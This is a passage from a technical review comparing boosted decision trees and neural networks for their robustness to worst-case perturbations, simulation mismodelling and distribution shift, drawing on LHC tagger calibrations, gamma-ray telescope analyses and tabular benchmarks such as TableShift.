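Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, limited the changes to each event and to the sample as a whole. In the first two tasks below, they assumed uncertainties of 2% on momenta and 0.1% on angles, and no input could change by more than three times its uncertainty. Their algorithm also penalised visible changes in the histograms and changes that mostly went in one direction. They compared each network with a few simple cuts at the same background rejection.

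| Task | Network | Weights | Signal efficiency | AUC | Signal efficiency of the simple cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-quark pairs or W-boson pairs | Dense | about 7,000 | 0.600 → 0.580 | 0.842 → 0.815 | 0.394 → 0.394 |
| Quark jets or gluon jets | Graph | about 100,000 | 0.794 → 0.781 | 0.704 → 0.692 | 0.571 → 0.563 |
| Missing momentum above or below 60 GeV | Transformer | about 400,000 | 0.490 → 0.480 | 0.668 → 0.658 | 0.405 → 0.401 |

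The fooling ratios were 2% to 3%, far below those of CONSERVAttack. The tasks differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the limit on how much each event could be changed. Most of the events that changed class were already close to the cut. Training on a mixture of original and altered events removed most of the loss.

Flek and colleagues trained a second classifier to distinguish the altered top-quark events from the originals. Its AUC was 0.495, no better than guessing. However, the two sets of events must differ, because the first network's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.815, and it depends only on the distributions of signal and background. If the scores are roughly Gaussian and both classes contribute equally to the fall, the first network's score would separate altered from original signal with an AUC of about 0.52. The second classifier therefore probably missed a small difference.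 A physicist could easily miss it too, so the test still serves its purpose.

The smallest network degraded most. Flek and colleagues suggest that it relies on a few dominant inputs, while larger networks base their decisions on many. This seems to contradict the complexity view, but the three networks had different tasks, inputs and training samples. Their AUCs also started from different levels, and measured as a fraction of the AUC above 0.5, the losses are 8%, 6% and 6%, a small difference. Nachman and Shimmin's comparison of shorter and longer training is cleaner because it kept the network and task the same.

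### Why simple cuts are not a stand-in for trees

The simple cuts lost almost nothing, but Flek and colleagues calculated the changes to harm the networks, not the cuts. The result therefore does not show that trees, which also use thresholds, would be stable. One of the cuts required the leading jet to have a momentum above 60 GeV, and changes of up to 6% aimed at that cut could push any event between 60 and 63.8 GeV below it. For quark and gluon jets, the cuts lost 0.008 ± 0.005 in signal efficiency and the graph network lost 0.013 ± 0.003, so it is not clear which lost more.

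A boosted decision tree (BDT) also has far more thresholds than a selection made with a few cuts. In LHCb's smearing test, an ordinary BDT was far less stable than simple cuts. *Boosted decision trees* (2022), a review for physicists, warns that BDTs can focus on small regions where the known uncertainties may not hold.

None of these physics studies tested decision trees. Most of their algorithms use the gradient of the network's score, so they do not work on a BDT. The algorithm that redraws values at random needs only the classifier's output, so physicists could use it on a BDT without changes.

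### Fooling boosted trees

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) gives an exact method for calculating worst-case changes for trees. The thresholds of all the trees divide each input's range into intervals, and the score cannot change while every input stays in its interval. Suppose an input is 0.30 and its nearest thresholds are 0.28 and 0.45. Moving it into the lower interval requires a change of 0.02, and into the upper one 0.15. An optimisation program then finds the combination of intervals that alters the classification with the smallest total change to the inputs.

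Kantchelian and colleagues trained several models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in images of 784 pixels. Boosted trees and a neural network each misclassified 0.25% of test images, and a random forest misclassified 0.20%. The researchers then took 100 images that every model had classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to each image that would make each model misclassify it. They measured the size of a change in four ways: the number of pixels changed, the sum of the changes, the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, and the largest change to any pixel. The boosted trees and the random forest were the least robust models on all four measures.

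The comparison is slightly unfair to the trees, because the researchers could calculate the smallest change exactly for the trees but only approximately for the network, so the network's true smallest change might be smaller than the one they found. However, they also tested a model equivalent to a shallow network, for which they could calculate the change exactly. Its robustness was very similar to the network's, so the method probably doesn't fully explain the trees' low ranking.

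Whether the result carries over to physics is less clear. Many pixels in these images are blank, and a tree may put a threshold just above zero, so that a barely visible change crosses it. Physics inputs are usually spread more evenly, and physicists know roughly the size of the errors on each one. The study also counted changes to a hundred individual images rather than measuring the loss of efficiency over a sample.

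Decision trees can be stable under random input changes, as in the MiniBooNE results, and still be easy to fool with worst-case changes. Random changes cross some thresholds that raise a tree's score and others that lower it, so their effects partly cancel. A worst-case search selects only the crossings that make the classification worse.

### Trees that resist worst-case changes

Kantchelian and colleagues tried to fix this weakness by adding an altered copy of every training image in each boosting round, with up to 28 pixels changed to fool the current model. After 1,000 rounds, the trees were slightly more accurate than before, and harder to fool by changing a few pixels than any other model in the study. But they became easier to fool according to the other three measures, which allow small changes to many pixels. This is a serious limitation for physicists, because a miscalibrated detector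 usually changes many inputs slightly.

Later methods change how the trees choose their thresholds. For each possible threshold, the algorithm in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* finds the events within a distance ε, since a change of size ε could move only those to the other side. It estimates how badly the split would perform if these events moved in the most harmful way, then chooses the split with the best worst-case result. On handwritten digits, changes too small to notice by eye fooled ordinary boosted trees, while fooling the robust trees required changes so large that the altered digit began to look like another one. LHCb's bonsai BDT also restricted the thresholds, but without calculating a worst case.

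Two developments make the method more suitable for physics. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes algorithms that let the user set a separate limit on the change to each input, such as its measurement uncertainty. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes training in which only a fraction of events are assumed to change in the worst way. Lowering that fraction reduces the loss of accuracy on ordinary events, which would suit physicists who doubt that every error is a worst case.

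*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports a method that beat both adversarial training and the ε-based splitting method on all eight of its datasets. But making the models robust to larger input changes consistently lowered their accuracy, as it does for networks.

There is little evidence on how robust trees compare with robust networks on the kind of data physicists use. The 2019 study compared them on images because there were no established tabular benchmarks for robust networks, although its method is mainly suited to tables. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) later tested over 200 models on tables from finance, healthcare and security, but all the models were neural networks.

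### Whether real errors act like worst cases

The main objection to worst-case tests is that a simulation's errors are not chosen to fool the classifier. Nachman and Shimmin accept this point. If the errors were independent of each other and of the classifier, their effects on the classifier's output would mostly cancel, as the effects of the random changes did in the toy example. A worst-case test could then lead physicists to give up performance to guard against errors that will almost never occur.

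Nachman and Shimmin reply that physicists cannot rule out the harmful changes. Physicists could check whether a given change was realistic if they knew the uncertainty on every combination of 200 inputs, but they do not. The usual comparison of two simulation programs tests only one direction of change. Flek and colleagues likewise describe the losses in their three networks as a range of possible effects, not a bias that must exist in nature.

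A stronger reply is that the classifier is not independent of the simulation's errors, because it learns from the simulation. The MiniFool paper points out that a network can learn features that exist only because of mismodelling. The earlier toy classifier with two inputs had this problem when one input separated the classes only in the simulation. For that input, the data differed from the simulation in the direction that harmed the classifier, although nobody chose that direction. The same could happen to a BDT.

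Worst-case changes also don't depend much on the exact weights. Bechtle and colleagues altered Higgs events to fool one network, then tested them on others with the same design but different random starting weights. The average fooling ratio was still about 70%. The weak points therefore come largely from the training data and the design, which stay the same when a network is retrained. None of these physics studies tested whether changes that fool a network also fool a BDT.

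Random and worst-case robustness are also connected. If a classifier's boundary is flat and an event lies 2.33σ from it, random noise of width σ in each input pushes 1% of copies of the event across. With 200 inputs, a typical random change has a length of √200 σ, or about 14σ, which is about six times the length of the shortest change that crosses the boundary. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) found that image networks behave roughly this way, and that their error rates under noise predicted how close the worst-case changes would be. Random smearing tests may therefore give some information about a network's worst-case robustness. A BDT's boundary is made of steps, so the prediction may not work as well for trees.

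Evidence from recorded data is limited and mixed. CMS found that jet classifiers more resistant to worst-case shifts also agreed better between simulation and data, which suggests that some real simulation errors resemble those shifts. However, Bechtle and colleagues applied their detector of altered events to real CMS collisions from 2012, and at strict thresholds it accepted about 80% of them as unaltered, almost the same share as for simulated events. They conclude that worst-case behaviour alone probably can't explain why classifiers do worse on real data. But the detector was trained to recognise only one algorithm's changes, so it could miss other kinds of error.

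## Trees and networks tested on recorded detector data

Testing on recorded events exposes classifiers to a simulation's actual errors, which perturbation tests only imitate. An ideal comparison would train trees and networks on the same simulated events with the same inputs, then measure how well each separates signal from background in recorded data. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider and at gamma-ray telescopes have come closest, but each of their comparisons leaves out part of this design.

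### Top-quark and W-boson jets at ATLAS

A tagger is a classifier that identifies the origin of a jet. In *Performance of top-quark and W-boson tagging with ATLAS in Run 2*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2019, first released in 2018) compared BDTs with deep networks as taggers for W bosons and top quarks. The inputs were high-level quantities, such as the jet's mass and measures of its two-part or three-part structure.

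The collaboration chose inputs for the BDTs by repeatedly adding the one that helped most, until further inputs brought no gain. This gave 11 inputs for W bosons and 10 for top quarks. Networks take longer to train, so for them the collaboration compared predefined groups of inputs. The best groups had 12 inputs for W bosons and 13 for top quarks.

In simulated events, the BDTs and networks rejected background about equally well at every signal efficiency. For top quarks, both rejected roughly twice as much background as cuts on two quantities. Because the BDTs and networks performed so similarly, the collaboration reported only the networks' performance on recorded data. It says it also studied the BDTs and found similar performance, but it gives no numbers and may be referring only to simulation.

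The collaboration recorded the events in 2015 and 2016. To collect real top-quark and W-boson jets, it selected events with two top quarks, one of which had decayed to an electron or muon. The networks' signal efficiencies agreed with the simulation within the uncertainties, but the uncertainties were about 50% for W bosons and 15% for top quarks. They came mostly from the simulation of top-quark events, which the collaboration needed to subtract jets that contained only part of a decay.

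Uncertainties this large would hide most of these differences. When MiniBooNE changed its optical model, the network lost 21.4% of its signal and the BDT lost 8.3%. The W-boson measurement could not have detected a loss of either size, and the top-quark measurement could barely have detected the larger one.

The collaboration also measured background rejection, using events with ordinary jets. The simulated distributions of the taggers' scores and main inputs generally agreed with recorded data to within about 20%. In events with several jets, Pythia predicted the rejection correctly and Herwig underestimated it. The two programs' predictions differed more for complex taggers than for simple ones. For top quarks, they differed most for a network that used the ten highest-momentum energy deposits directly, less for the network with high-level inputs, and least for the simple cuts. This fits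 the complexity view, but the collaboration shows no such result for a BDT.

The CMS paper *Identification of heavy, energetic, hadronically decaying particles using machine-learning techniques* (2020) compares the scores of a BDT called N3-BDT, and of networks such as DeepAK8, in recorded and simulated events with a single muon. N3-BDT uses jets with a radius of 1.5 and DeepAK8 uses jets with a radius of 0.8, so any difference in how well their simulated and recorded scores agree could come from the jets.

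### Bottom-jet taggers at CMS

Both collaborations have also tested trees and networks on recorded jets from bottom quarks. The CMS Collaboration's 2017 study, which used collisions from 2016, includes two networks and a BDT:

- CSVv2 is a network with one hidden layer.
- DeepCSV is a network with four hidden layers of 100 units and nearly the same inputs as CSVv2.
- cMVAv2 is a BDT that combines the scores of six other taggers. Two of the six are versions of CSVv2, and two look for an electron or a muon inside the jet.

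CMS chose three cuts for each tagger, called loose, medium and tight, which let through roughly 10%, 1% and 0.1% of simulated light jets.

| Tagger | Model | Signal efficiency, loose | Signal efficiency, medium | Signal efficiency, tight | Light jets that pass the loose cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSVv2 | Small network | 81% | 63% | 41% | 8.9% |
| cMVAv2 | BDT | 84% | 66% | 46% | 8.3% |
| DeepCSV | Deep network | 84% | 68% | 50% | 11% |

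For bottom jets with the momentum typical of top-quark events, the scale factors of all the taggers fell from about 0.99 at the loose cut to 0.95 at the tight cut. The uncertainty was 1% to 1.5% for jets between 70 and 100 GeV and 3% to 5% at the highest momenta. At the tight cut, a factor of 0.95 reduces DeepCSV's efficiency from 50% to 47.5% and the BDT's from 46% to 43.7%. The BDT was therefore not visibly more stable than the networks. The deep network did no worse than the small one, although the complexity view would predict a larger loss for the deep network.

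This is weak evidence about trees in general, because the BDT, cMVAv2, uses the scores of a network, CSVv2. If CSVv2 responds wrongly to real jets, the error affects cMVAv2 too. The BDT's inputs also limited its calibration. CMS could measure scale factors for CSVv2 and DeepCSV in a second sample, of jets that contain a muon. That sample would have biased the result for cMVAv2, which uses information about the muon as an input.

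Light jets passed the cuts more often in recorded data than in simulation over a broad range of momenta. The efficiency for bottom jets was lower in data, so the taggers separated real jets less well than simulated ones. The uncertainty on the light-jet scale factors was 5% to 10% at the loose cut and 20% to 30% at the tight cut. A 15% difference in background between a BDT and a network, like the one that smearing added at MiniBooNE, would be smaller than the uncertainty at the tight cut.

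CMS identified several causes of the mismatch. The taggers rely on how far tracks pass from the collision point, and small errors in the alignment of the tracking detector affect that measurement. Real jets also contained about 1.3 times as many K⁰ₛ particles and 1.5 times as many Λ particles as the simulation predicted. Both travel some distance before decaying, so they can make a light jet look like a bottom jet. In early 2016, the electronics that read out part of the tracker became saturated, which reduced the taggers' performance until CMS fixed the problem.

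### Bottom-jet taggers at ATLAS

*ATLAS b-jet identification performance and efficiency measurement with tt̄ events* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2019) provides a cleaner comparison. The collaboration calibrated a BDT called MV2 and a network called DL1 on the same collisions from 2015 to 2017. MV2 has 1,000 trees, and DL1 has eight hidden layers. The collaboration trained both on the same mixture of simulated events. DL1 used all of MV2's inputs and several more that describe particle decays typical of charm jets.

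The table shows each tagger's background rejection in simulation.

| Signal efficiency | Light jets, MV2 | Light jets, DL1 | Charm jets, MV2 | Charm jets, DL1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,200 | 1,300 | 23 | 27 |
| 70% | 300 | 390 | 8.9 | 9.4 |
| 77% | 110 | 130 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 85% | 25 | 29 | 2.7 | 2.6 |

The collaboration attributes DL1's better rejection at 70% efficiency to its additional inputs rather than to its use of a neural network. The two taggers also select mostly the same bottom jets, with only about 3% passing one and failing the other at 70% efficiency.

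To measure the efficiencies in recorded data, the collaboration selected events with one electron, one muon and exactly two jets, about 85% of which come from pairs of top quarks. It paired each jet with the electron or muon most likely to come from the same top quark. A pair with a combined mass above 175 GeV is too heavy to come from a top quark, so the collaboration used events with such pairs to estimate how many of the jets were not bottom jets.

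The scale factors were close to 1 for both taggers, at all four cuts and across the measured range of jet momentum. For MV2 at 70% efficiency, the total uncertainty was 7.7% for jets between 20 and 30 GeV, about 1% between 40 and 250 GeV, and 3.1% above that. The results for DL1 were similar. The collaboration did not publish the uncertainty on the difference between the two taggers, which would be smaller than either tagger's own uncertainty because both measurements use the same jets.

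The taggers did differ at very high momentum, where there were too few recorded bottom jets for a measurement. Above 400 GeV, the collaboration extended the last measured scale factor and estimated the additional uncertainty by varying the simulation. Around 1,000 GeV, DL1's efficiency falls steeply as momentum rises, while that of MV2, the BDT, stays almost constant. An error in the jet's measured energy therefore changes DL1's predicted efficiency much more. This evidence comes from simulation, and the extra inputs may again have contributed to the difference.

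### What a scale factor near 1 shows

A scale factor near 1 means that the simulation predicted the efficiency correctly at one cut. It does not show that the classifier kept its ability to separate signal from background. The earlier toy classifier with Gaussian scores and a cut at 1 illustrates this:

| Recorded scores | Signal scale factor | Background scale factor | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as simulation | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
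| Both means up by 0.2 | 1.16 | 1.6 | 0.92 |
| Both widths 1.2 | 1.00 | 2.1 | 0.88 |

When the signal and background means both move up, the scale factors are far from 1 even though the classifier separates the two classes as well as before. When both distributions widen, the classifier gets worse but the signal scale factor is still exactly 1. Physicists need both the signal and background scale factors to tell these cases apart, but the ATLAS measurement covers only bottom jets.

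A scale factor also compares a classifier's efficiency in real data only with its efficiency in simulation. A tagger that accepted 70% of jets at random would have a scale factor of 1 for every kind of jet. To compare degradation, physicists would need to measure how well each tagger separates real jets, both as trained and after training on a more accurate simulation. The CMS and ATLAS results show that the BDTs and networks had similar signal efficiencies in recorded data relative to simulation, but not how much performance either would have regained with better training events.

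### Gamma-ray telescopes

Gamma-ray astronomers can make a more direct test. When a gamma ray hits the atmosphere, it starts an air shower that gives off a brief flash of Cherenkov light. A ground-based telescope records an image of the flash. Charged cosmic rays produce similar images and are much more common, so a classifier has to reject them.

The recorded images have no labels, but gamma rays from a source arrive from its direction, while cosmic rays arrive from all directions. Astronomers therefore count the events that seem to come from a known source, such as the Crab Nebula, and subtract the count for an empty patch of sky. The difference, called the excess, estimates how many gamma rays the classifier kept. The significance, in standard deviations (σ), measures how clearly the excess stands out from random fluctuations in the background.

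The standard method reduces each image to a few quantities, such as the length, width and brightness of the bright spot. A random forest uses these to classify the event and estimate its energy and direction. An image network uses the pixels directly. To compare the two fairly, astronomers adjust the network's cut until both methods keep the same amount of background in recorded data. The collider studies do not compare methods at equal background efficiency on real events.

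Vuillaume, Jacquemont and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the Cherenkov Telescope Array first Large-Sized Telescope real data*, compared a forest of decision trees with a neural network on data from LST-1, a telescope with a 23-metre mirror on the Canary Island of La Palma. They trained both on the same simulated showers, then analysed one hour of observations of the galaxy Markarian 501 from March 2021 and a Crab observation from February 2020. *Full LST-1 data reconstruction with the use of convolutional neural networks* (2021) describes a separate test on a different Crab observation.

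In *The performance of the MAGIC telescopes using deep convolutional neural networks* (2022), Miener, Nieto and colleagues used 5.38 hours of Crab observations from 2016. The network received images from both MAGIC telescopes, which are also on La Palma.

| Telescope and source | Random forest | Image network |
|---|---|---|
| LST-1, Markarian 501 | 7.6σ | 9.8σ |
| LST-1, Crab, February 2020 | 12.0σ | 12.5σ |
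| LST-1, Crab, February 2020, after correcting the simulated night sky | 11.9σ | 14.3σ |
| LST-1, Crab, November 2020 | 6.2σ | 6.2σ |
| MAGIC, Crab, energies above 250 GeV | 66.6σ | 66.0σ |
| MAGIC, Crab, energies above 100 GeV | 83.7σ | 83.2σ |

In every case, the network did about as well as the forest or better, though some of the advantages are uncertain. On Markarian 501, the network's excess was 30% larger than the forest's, with an uncertainty of 23 percentage points. The small differences at MAGIC are well within the statistical uncertainties.

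Vuillaume and colleagues report that their network's gain over the forest was smaller on recorded data than on simulated events. The network also reconstructed the direction of Markarian 501 with a bias, and preliminary studies suggested that this was partly because the simulated and real telescopes pointed in different directions. In the November 2020 test, the network's directions were less precise than expected, probably also because of differences between simulation and data.

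### The effect of night-sky light

The two Crab rows for February 2020 come closest to a clean measurement of degradation on recorded data. The telescope's camera picks up light from the night sky, which is much brighter around the Crab than in the standard simulation. Vuillaume and colleagues measured the difference in pixels that contained only noise, added random noise to the simulated images to make up the difference, and retrained both methods. They then applied the old and new versions to the same observation, a control that the MiniBooNE smearing tests lacked.

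| Method | Simulated night sky | Excess | Background | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Too dark | 379 | 308 | 12.0σ |
| Random forest | Corrected | 376 | 305 | 11.9σ |
| Image network | Too dark | 395 | 302 | 12.5σ |
| Image network | Corrected | 476 | 317 | 14.3σ |

With the wrong sky, the network kept 17% fewer gamma rays than with the corrected sky and its significance was 13% lower, while the forest's result hardly changed. This fits the argument for trees, but even with the wrong sky the network matched the forest. The evidence comes from a single short observation. The network's gain of 81 gamma rays is about 2.5 times the statistical uncertainty on either excess, although the two analyses share much of that uncertainty because they use the same events.

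Vuillaume and colleagues think the forest's stability most likely comes from its inputs. Before calculating the length and width of an image, the standard method removes pixels that are likely to contain only noise. For the Crab, it required a pixel to have a signal above 6 photoelectrons (a unit of detected light) and a neighbour above 3. This removes most of the night-sky light before the forest receives the event, but it also loses some information, which they describe as a trade for robustness. The network received the whole image, including faint pixels that contain both useful information and noise.

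Vuillaume and colleagues did not test a network trained on the same few quantities, which might have been just as stable, or a forest trained on uncleaned images, which might have been as fragile. The MAGIC result is consistent with this explanation. Miener and colleagues gave their network images from which the standard software had removed most of the night-sky light, and it performed almost exactly like the forest. They did not test the network at a different sky brightness, so the result does not show that cleaning made it more stable.

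*Investigations of the Systematic Uncertainties in Convolutional Neural Network Based Analysis* (2022), which studied only networks, confirms that night-sky light matters. Of the changes in observing conditions it examined, the level of night-sky light had the largest effect on performance. The effect was strongest when the noise was high and weaker for high-energy showers, which produce brighter images. Night-sky brightness varies between observations and even within one field of view near the centre of the galaxy, so astronomers may have to simulate the specific conditions of some observations. They must then weigh the network's better performance against the computing time for new simulations and training.

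Parsons and Ohm (2019), in *Background Rejection in Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes using Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a larger gap between predicted and actual performance. They tested networks on data from H.E.S.S., an array of telescopes in Namibia, against an older method that uses scaled image quantities rather than trees. Simulation predicted that a network using the images would improve background rejection by 60%, and a simpler network using only summary quantities by 20%. On recorded data, the image network's improvement was about 20% to 25%, roughly what simulation had predicted for the simpler one. Parsons and Ohm suggest that the image network may have learned features of showers that the simulation reproduces incorrectly, but they could not identify which.

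### Where paired tests are missing

Neither MiniBooNE nor IceCube, the neutrino experiments described earlier, provides a paired test on recorded data. LHCb's change from BDTs to networks does not either, because the collision conditions changed at the same time.

Newer taggers make a paired test at the collider harder. By 2025, ATLAS had replaced MV2 and DL1 with GN2, a transformer network that uses the individual tracks in a jet. CMS had moved from DeepCSV to DeepJet and ParticleNet, and then to a transformer called UParT. These networks can process a variable number of particles, whereas a BDT needs a fixed list of inputs. Physicists could still train a BDT on summary quantities and compare it with one of these networks on recorded jets, but it would again be hard to tell whether a difference in results came from the model type or the inputs.

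## Trees and networks under real shifts in tabular data

Few tests on detector data compare trees and networks that use the same inputs. Researchers outside physics have run many more such comparisons on tabular data, where each row is one example. These tables are the closest match to a physicist's high-level inputs, but the shifts in them are between real populations, places or years, not between simulation and reality. If boosted trees generally lose less performance than networks when the data shift, the difference should appear in these tests. They can't show how either would respond to a particular error in a simulation.

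### TableShift

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, collected 15 tasks with yes-or-no labels from medicine, finance, education and public policy. For each task they held out one or more groups, trained models on the rest, and measured accuracy, the fraction of rows classified correctly, on new rows from both the training groups and the held-out groups. In one task, models trained to predict voter turnout in most of the United States were tested on the South. The tables have between about 8,000 and 5.9 million rows.

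They compared 19 methods: three kinds of boosted trees, a plain network, five networks designed for tables, and ten ways of training a network to resist shifts. For each method and task, they tried 100 settings and kept the one with the highest accuracy on unshifted data.

The table below averages results across the ten tasks with more than one training group. It omits two transformer networks that could not run on all ten.

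| Model | Type | Accuracy before the shift | Accuracy after | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 86.2% | 79.4% | 6.8 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 85.7% | 78.3% | 7.4 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 85.6% | 78.1% | 7.5 |
| NODE | Network modelled on trees | 85.3% | 78.1% | 7.2 |
| Plain network | Network | 84.5% | 77.4% | 7.1 |
| ResNet | Network with shortcuts between layers | 84.4% | 77.3% | 7.1 |
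| TabTransformer | Transformer network | 83.5% | 75.9% | 7.6 |

The trees were one or two points ahead of most of the networks before the shift and about as far ahead after it. Gardner and colleagues concluded that no method consistently outperforms boosted trees.

Much of the trees' lead comes from one task, predicting length of stay in intensive care from about 8,600 training rows with a very large number of inputs. XGBoost scored 71.0% on it before the shift and 66.9% after. The plain network scored 59.9% and 54.4%, no better than always predicting the more common label. This fits the finding that many uninformative inputs hurt trees less than neural networks. On the other nine tasks, XGBoost averaged 87.4% before the shift and 79.6% after, and the plain network averaged 87.2% and 80.0%.

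CatBoost did best after the shift, with accuracy across the 15 tasks averaging 99.4% of the best any method reached, compared with 96.8% for the next-best method and 96.1% for the plain network. More than half of CatBoost's lead over XGBoost comes from one small loan-repayment task with 2,220 training rows.

Gardner and colleagues' choice of tasks may have put XGBoost and LightGBM at a disadvantage. They used these two models to select the tasks, and kept only those on which the tuned trees lost accuracy. Where several groups could plausibly have been held out, they chose the one that caused the trees the largest loss. This may be part of the reason that CatBoost lost less than the other two tree models. Selecting by the networks' losses instead might have made the networks look worse.

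### Starting ahead and losing less

Across all tasks and methods, accuracy before and after the shift had a correlation of 0.81. Part of this correlation arises because some tasks are easier than others. A task on which every model scores 97% before the shift will probably still have high scores after it. Averaging each method over the tasks removes most of this effect, and the correlation was still 0.96 on the ten tasks with several training groups and 0.83 on the other five. Weak methods also raise these correlations, because they did badly both before and after the shift.

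Suppose that every model loses seven points, so one that starts at 86% ends at 79% and one that starts at 84% ends at 77%. The first is still the better choice after the shift, but it has not degraded less. For that, it would have to end above the line that the other models follow, at 81%, for example. A physicist who only wants the best classifier may not care about this difference, but the claim about trees is that they lose less. MiniBooNE's boosted trees also already had most of their lead before smearing.

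The relation is too loose to predict the result for each task. Public health insurance is a good example because its test sets contain hundreds of thousands of people. The held-out group differed in disability status, and the models started within about a point of each other and then separated.

| Model | Accuracy before the shift | Accuracy after | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 81.4% | 69.0% | 12.4 |
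| ResNet | 81.0% | 67.2% | 13.8 |
| XGBoost | 80.5% | 66.1% | 14.4 |
| LightGBM | 80.3% | 63.9% | 16.4 |
| Plain network | 80.8% | 61.2% | 19.6 |
| TabTransformer | 80.3% | 58.8% | 21.5 |

The plain network lost more than any of the trees, but ResNet lost less than two of them. Networks differed from each other by up to eight points. The order was different for predicting hypertension, where LightGBM lost 4.4 points, CatBoost 7.1, the plain network 8.1 and XGBoost 8.3. Some of these differences may come from luck in tuning, since the main results come from a single run per method and task. Gardner and colleagues repeated three tasks with different random seeds and found little variation overall, but hypertension was one of the few exceptions.

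They also reported that the training methods designed to resist shifts reduced the drop in accuracy only by lowering accuracy before the shift. The averages for most of these methods make the reduction look larger than it is, because they leave out the education task, which had too many training groups for those methods. Most models lost about 35 points on that task. Group DRO, which trains a network to do well on its worst training group, could run on nine of the ten tasks. On those nine it lost 4.1 points, compared with 4.0 for the plain network and 3.5 for CatBoost, so in this benchmark, training a plain network to resist shifts did not make it more stable than ordinary trees.

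### Changed class proportions

Accuracy fell more where the proportion of "yes" labels had changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7. Together, accuracy before the shift and the change in proportions explained about 99% of the variation in accuracy after it.

Accuracy depends on the proportions even if the classifier separates the classes as well as before. If a fraction π of the rows have the label "yes",

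accuracy = π × (signal efficiency) + (1 − π) × (1 − background efficiency)

where "yes" rows count as signal. Take a classifier with a signal efficiency of 40% and a background efficiency of 5%. With 22% "yes" rows its accuracy is 83%, and with 64% it is 60%. These are the proportions before and after the shift in the health insurance task. The classifier in this example has the same AUC and the same efficiencies in both cases, so a physicist would not say that it had degraded.

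In some tasks, most or all methods score the same as always giving the more common answer. The childhood lead task is to predict which children have raised blood lead levels. In the training groups' test rows, 2.9% are positive, against 8.0% in the held-out group. Every method scored about 97.1% before the shift and 92.0% after, the same as answering "no" for every child. On the loan task, eight of the twelve methods that ran, including XGBoost, scored 74.5% before the shift and 43.1% after, which again matches always giving the more common answer. These tasks add to the correlation across the benchmark but can't show whether a tree or a network is more stable.

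Gardner and colleagues also estimated how much the inputs changed and how much the relation between inputs and labels changed, but found no clear link between either and the loss. They caution that these estimates are approximate.

### Earlier tests on subgroups and regions

*Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022), which came a year before TableShift, tested whether trees do well on every part of a population. The study used eight datasets with 1,000 to about 500,000 rows and divided each into four groups by two attributes, usually race and sex. It compared 17 kinds of model in more than 340,000 configurations and measured accuracy on the whole population and on the group where each model did worst.

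On both measures, the trees matched or beat the networks trained for robustness. XGBoost was significantly better than two such networks on three of the four largest datasets. The robust methods also needed much more computation. Training 12,000 XGBoost models on the largest dataset took one day on a processor, while 3,250 runs of one robust network took 58 days on a graphics processor.

The study does not show that the trees are more stable. Overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy were closely related, with a median correlation of 0.87, and Gardner and colleagues think the trees did well on the worst group probably because they did well overall. The robust training methods need a smooth function, so the researchers could not use them on trees to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the training.

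Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), asked what kind of shift each test contains. Their benchmark, WhyShift, distinguishes a change in the inputs from a change in the relation between inputs and labels. In income prediction, for example, the inputs change if a region has more old people, while the relation changes if people with the same age, job and education earn less there. In the second case, a model trained elsewhere will be wrong about those people however well it learned its training data.

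One study trained 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations on five datasets, then tested the models on data from a different place or year. Accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points in 169 pairs of places or years. In 87% of those pairs, a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome caused over half of the loss.

The link between accuracy before and after the shift was much weaker in such cases. Liu and colleagues fitted a line to the results of each shift and calculated R², the share of the variation in accuracy after the shift that the line explains.

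| Shift | Loss due to a changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 89% | 0.19 |
| Severity of road accidents, California to Oregon | 60% | 0.04 |
| Insurance coverage in New York, 2010 to 2017 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older Californians (constructed) | 0% | 0.84 |

In physics, errors in a simulation usually affect signal and background differently, which also changes how the inputs relate to the class. The toy classifier whose second input stopped separating the classes is an extreme example. So a model's lead on simulated events may predict its lead on recorded data less well than TableShift's correlations suggest.

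The tree ensembles were competitive after the shift in six of the seven main tests, but their performance dropped at least as much as that of other methods between the two places or years. Liu and colleagues suggest that the trees may do better on the new data simply because they fit the original data better.

The cause of the shift could matter more than the choice of model. The income models lost about ten points when moved from California to Puerto Rico. After Liu and colleagues added each person's English proficiency as an input, an XGBoost model lost only about two points. The same input made no significant difference in South Dakota.

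### Pretrained tabular networks

Neural networks for tabular data have improved a lot since these benchmarks. TabPFN and similar models train in advance on millions of tables, most or all of them artificial. To predict the label of a row in a new table, the network reads that row together with the table's labelled rows and gives more weight to the more relevant ones. Its parameters do not change, so the user does not have to train it.

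In *Empirical Evaluation Of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine pretrained networks on the voting, loan repayment and childhood lead tasks from TableShift. They used each network's default settings and repeated each test with five random seeds. The networks' AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 after the shift, and networks that did better before the shift tended to do better after it. The drop was largest on childhood lead and smallest on voting.

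On the loan task, most of the models in TableShift lost 31 points of accuracy, while the pretrained networks lost at most 0.060 in AUC. Accuracy depends on class proportions and AUC does not, so the comparison suggests that changes in those proportions caused most of the accuracy loss, although the models differ.

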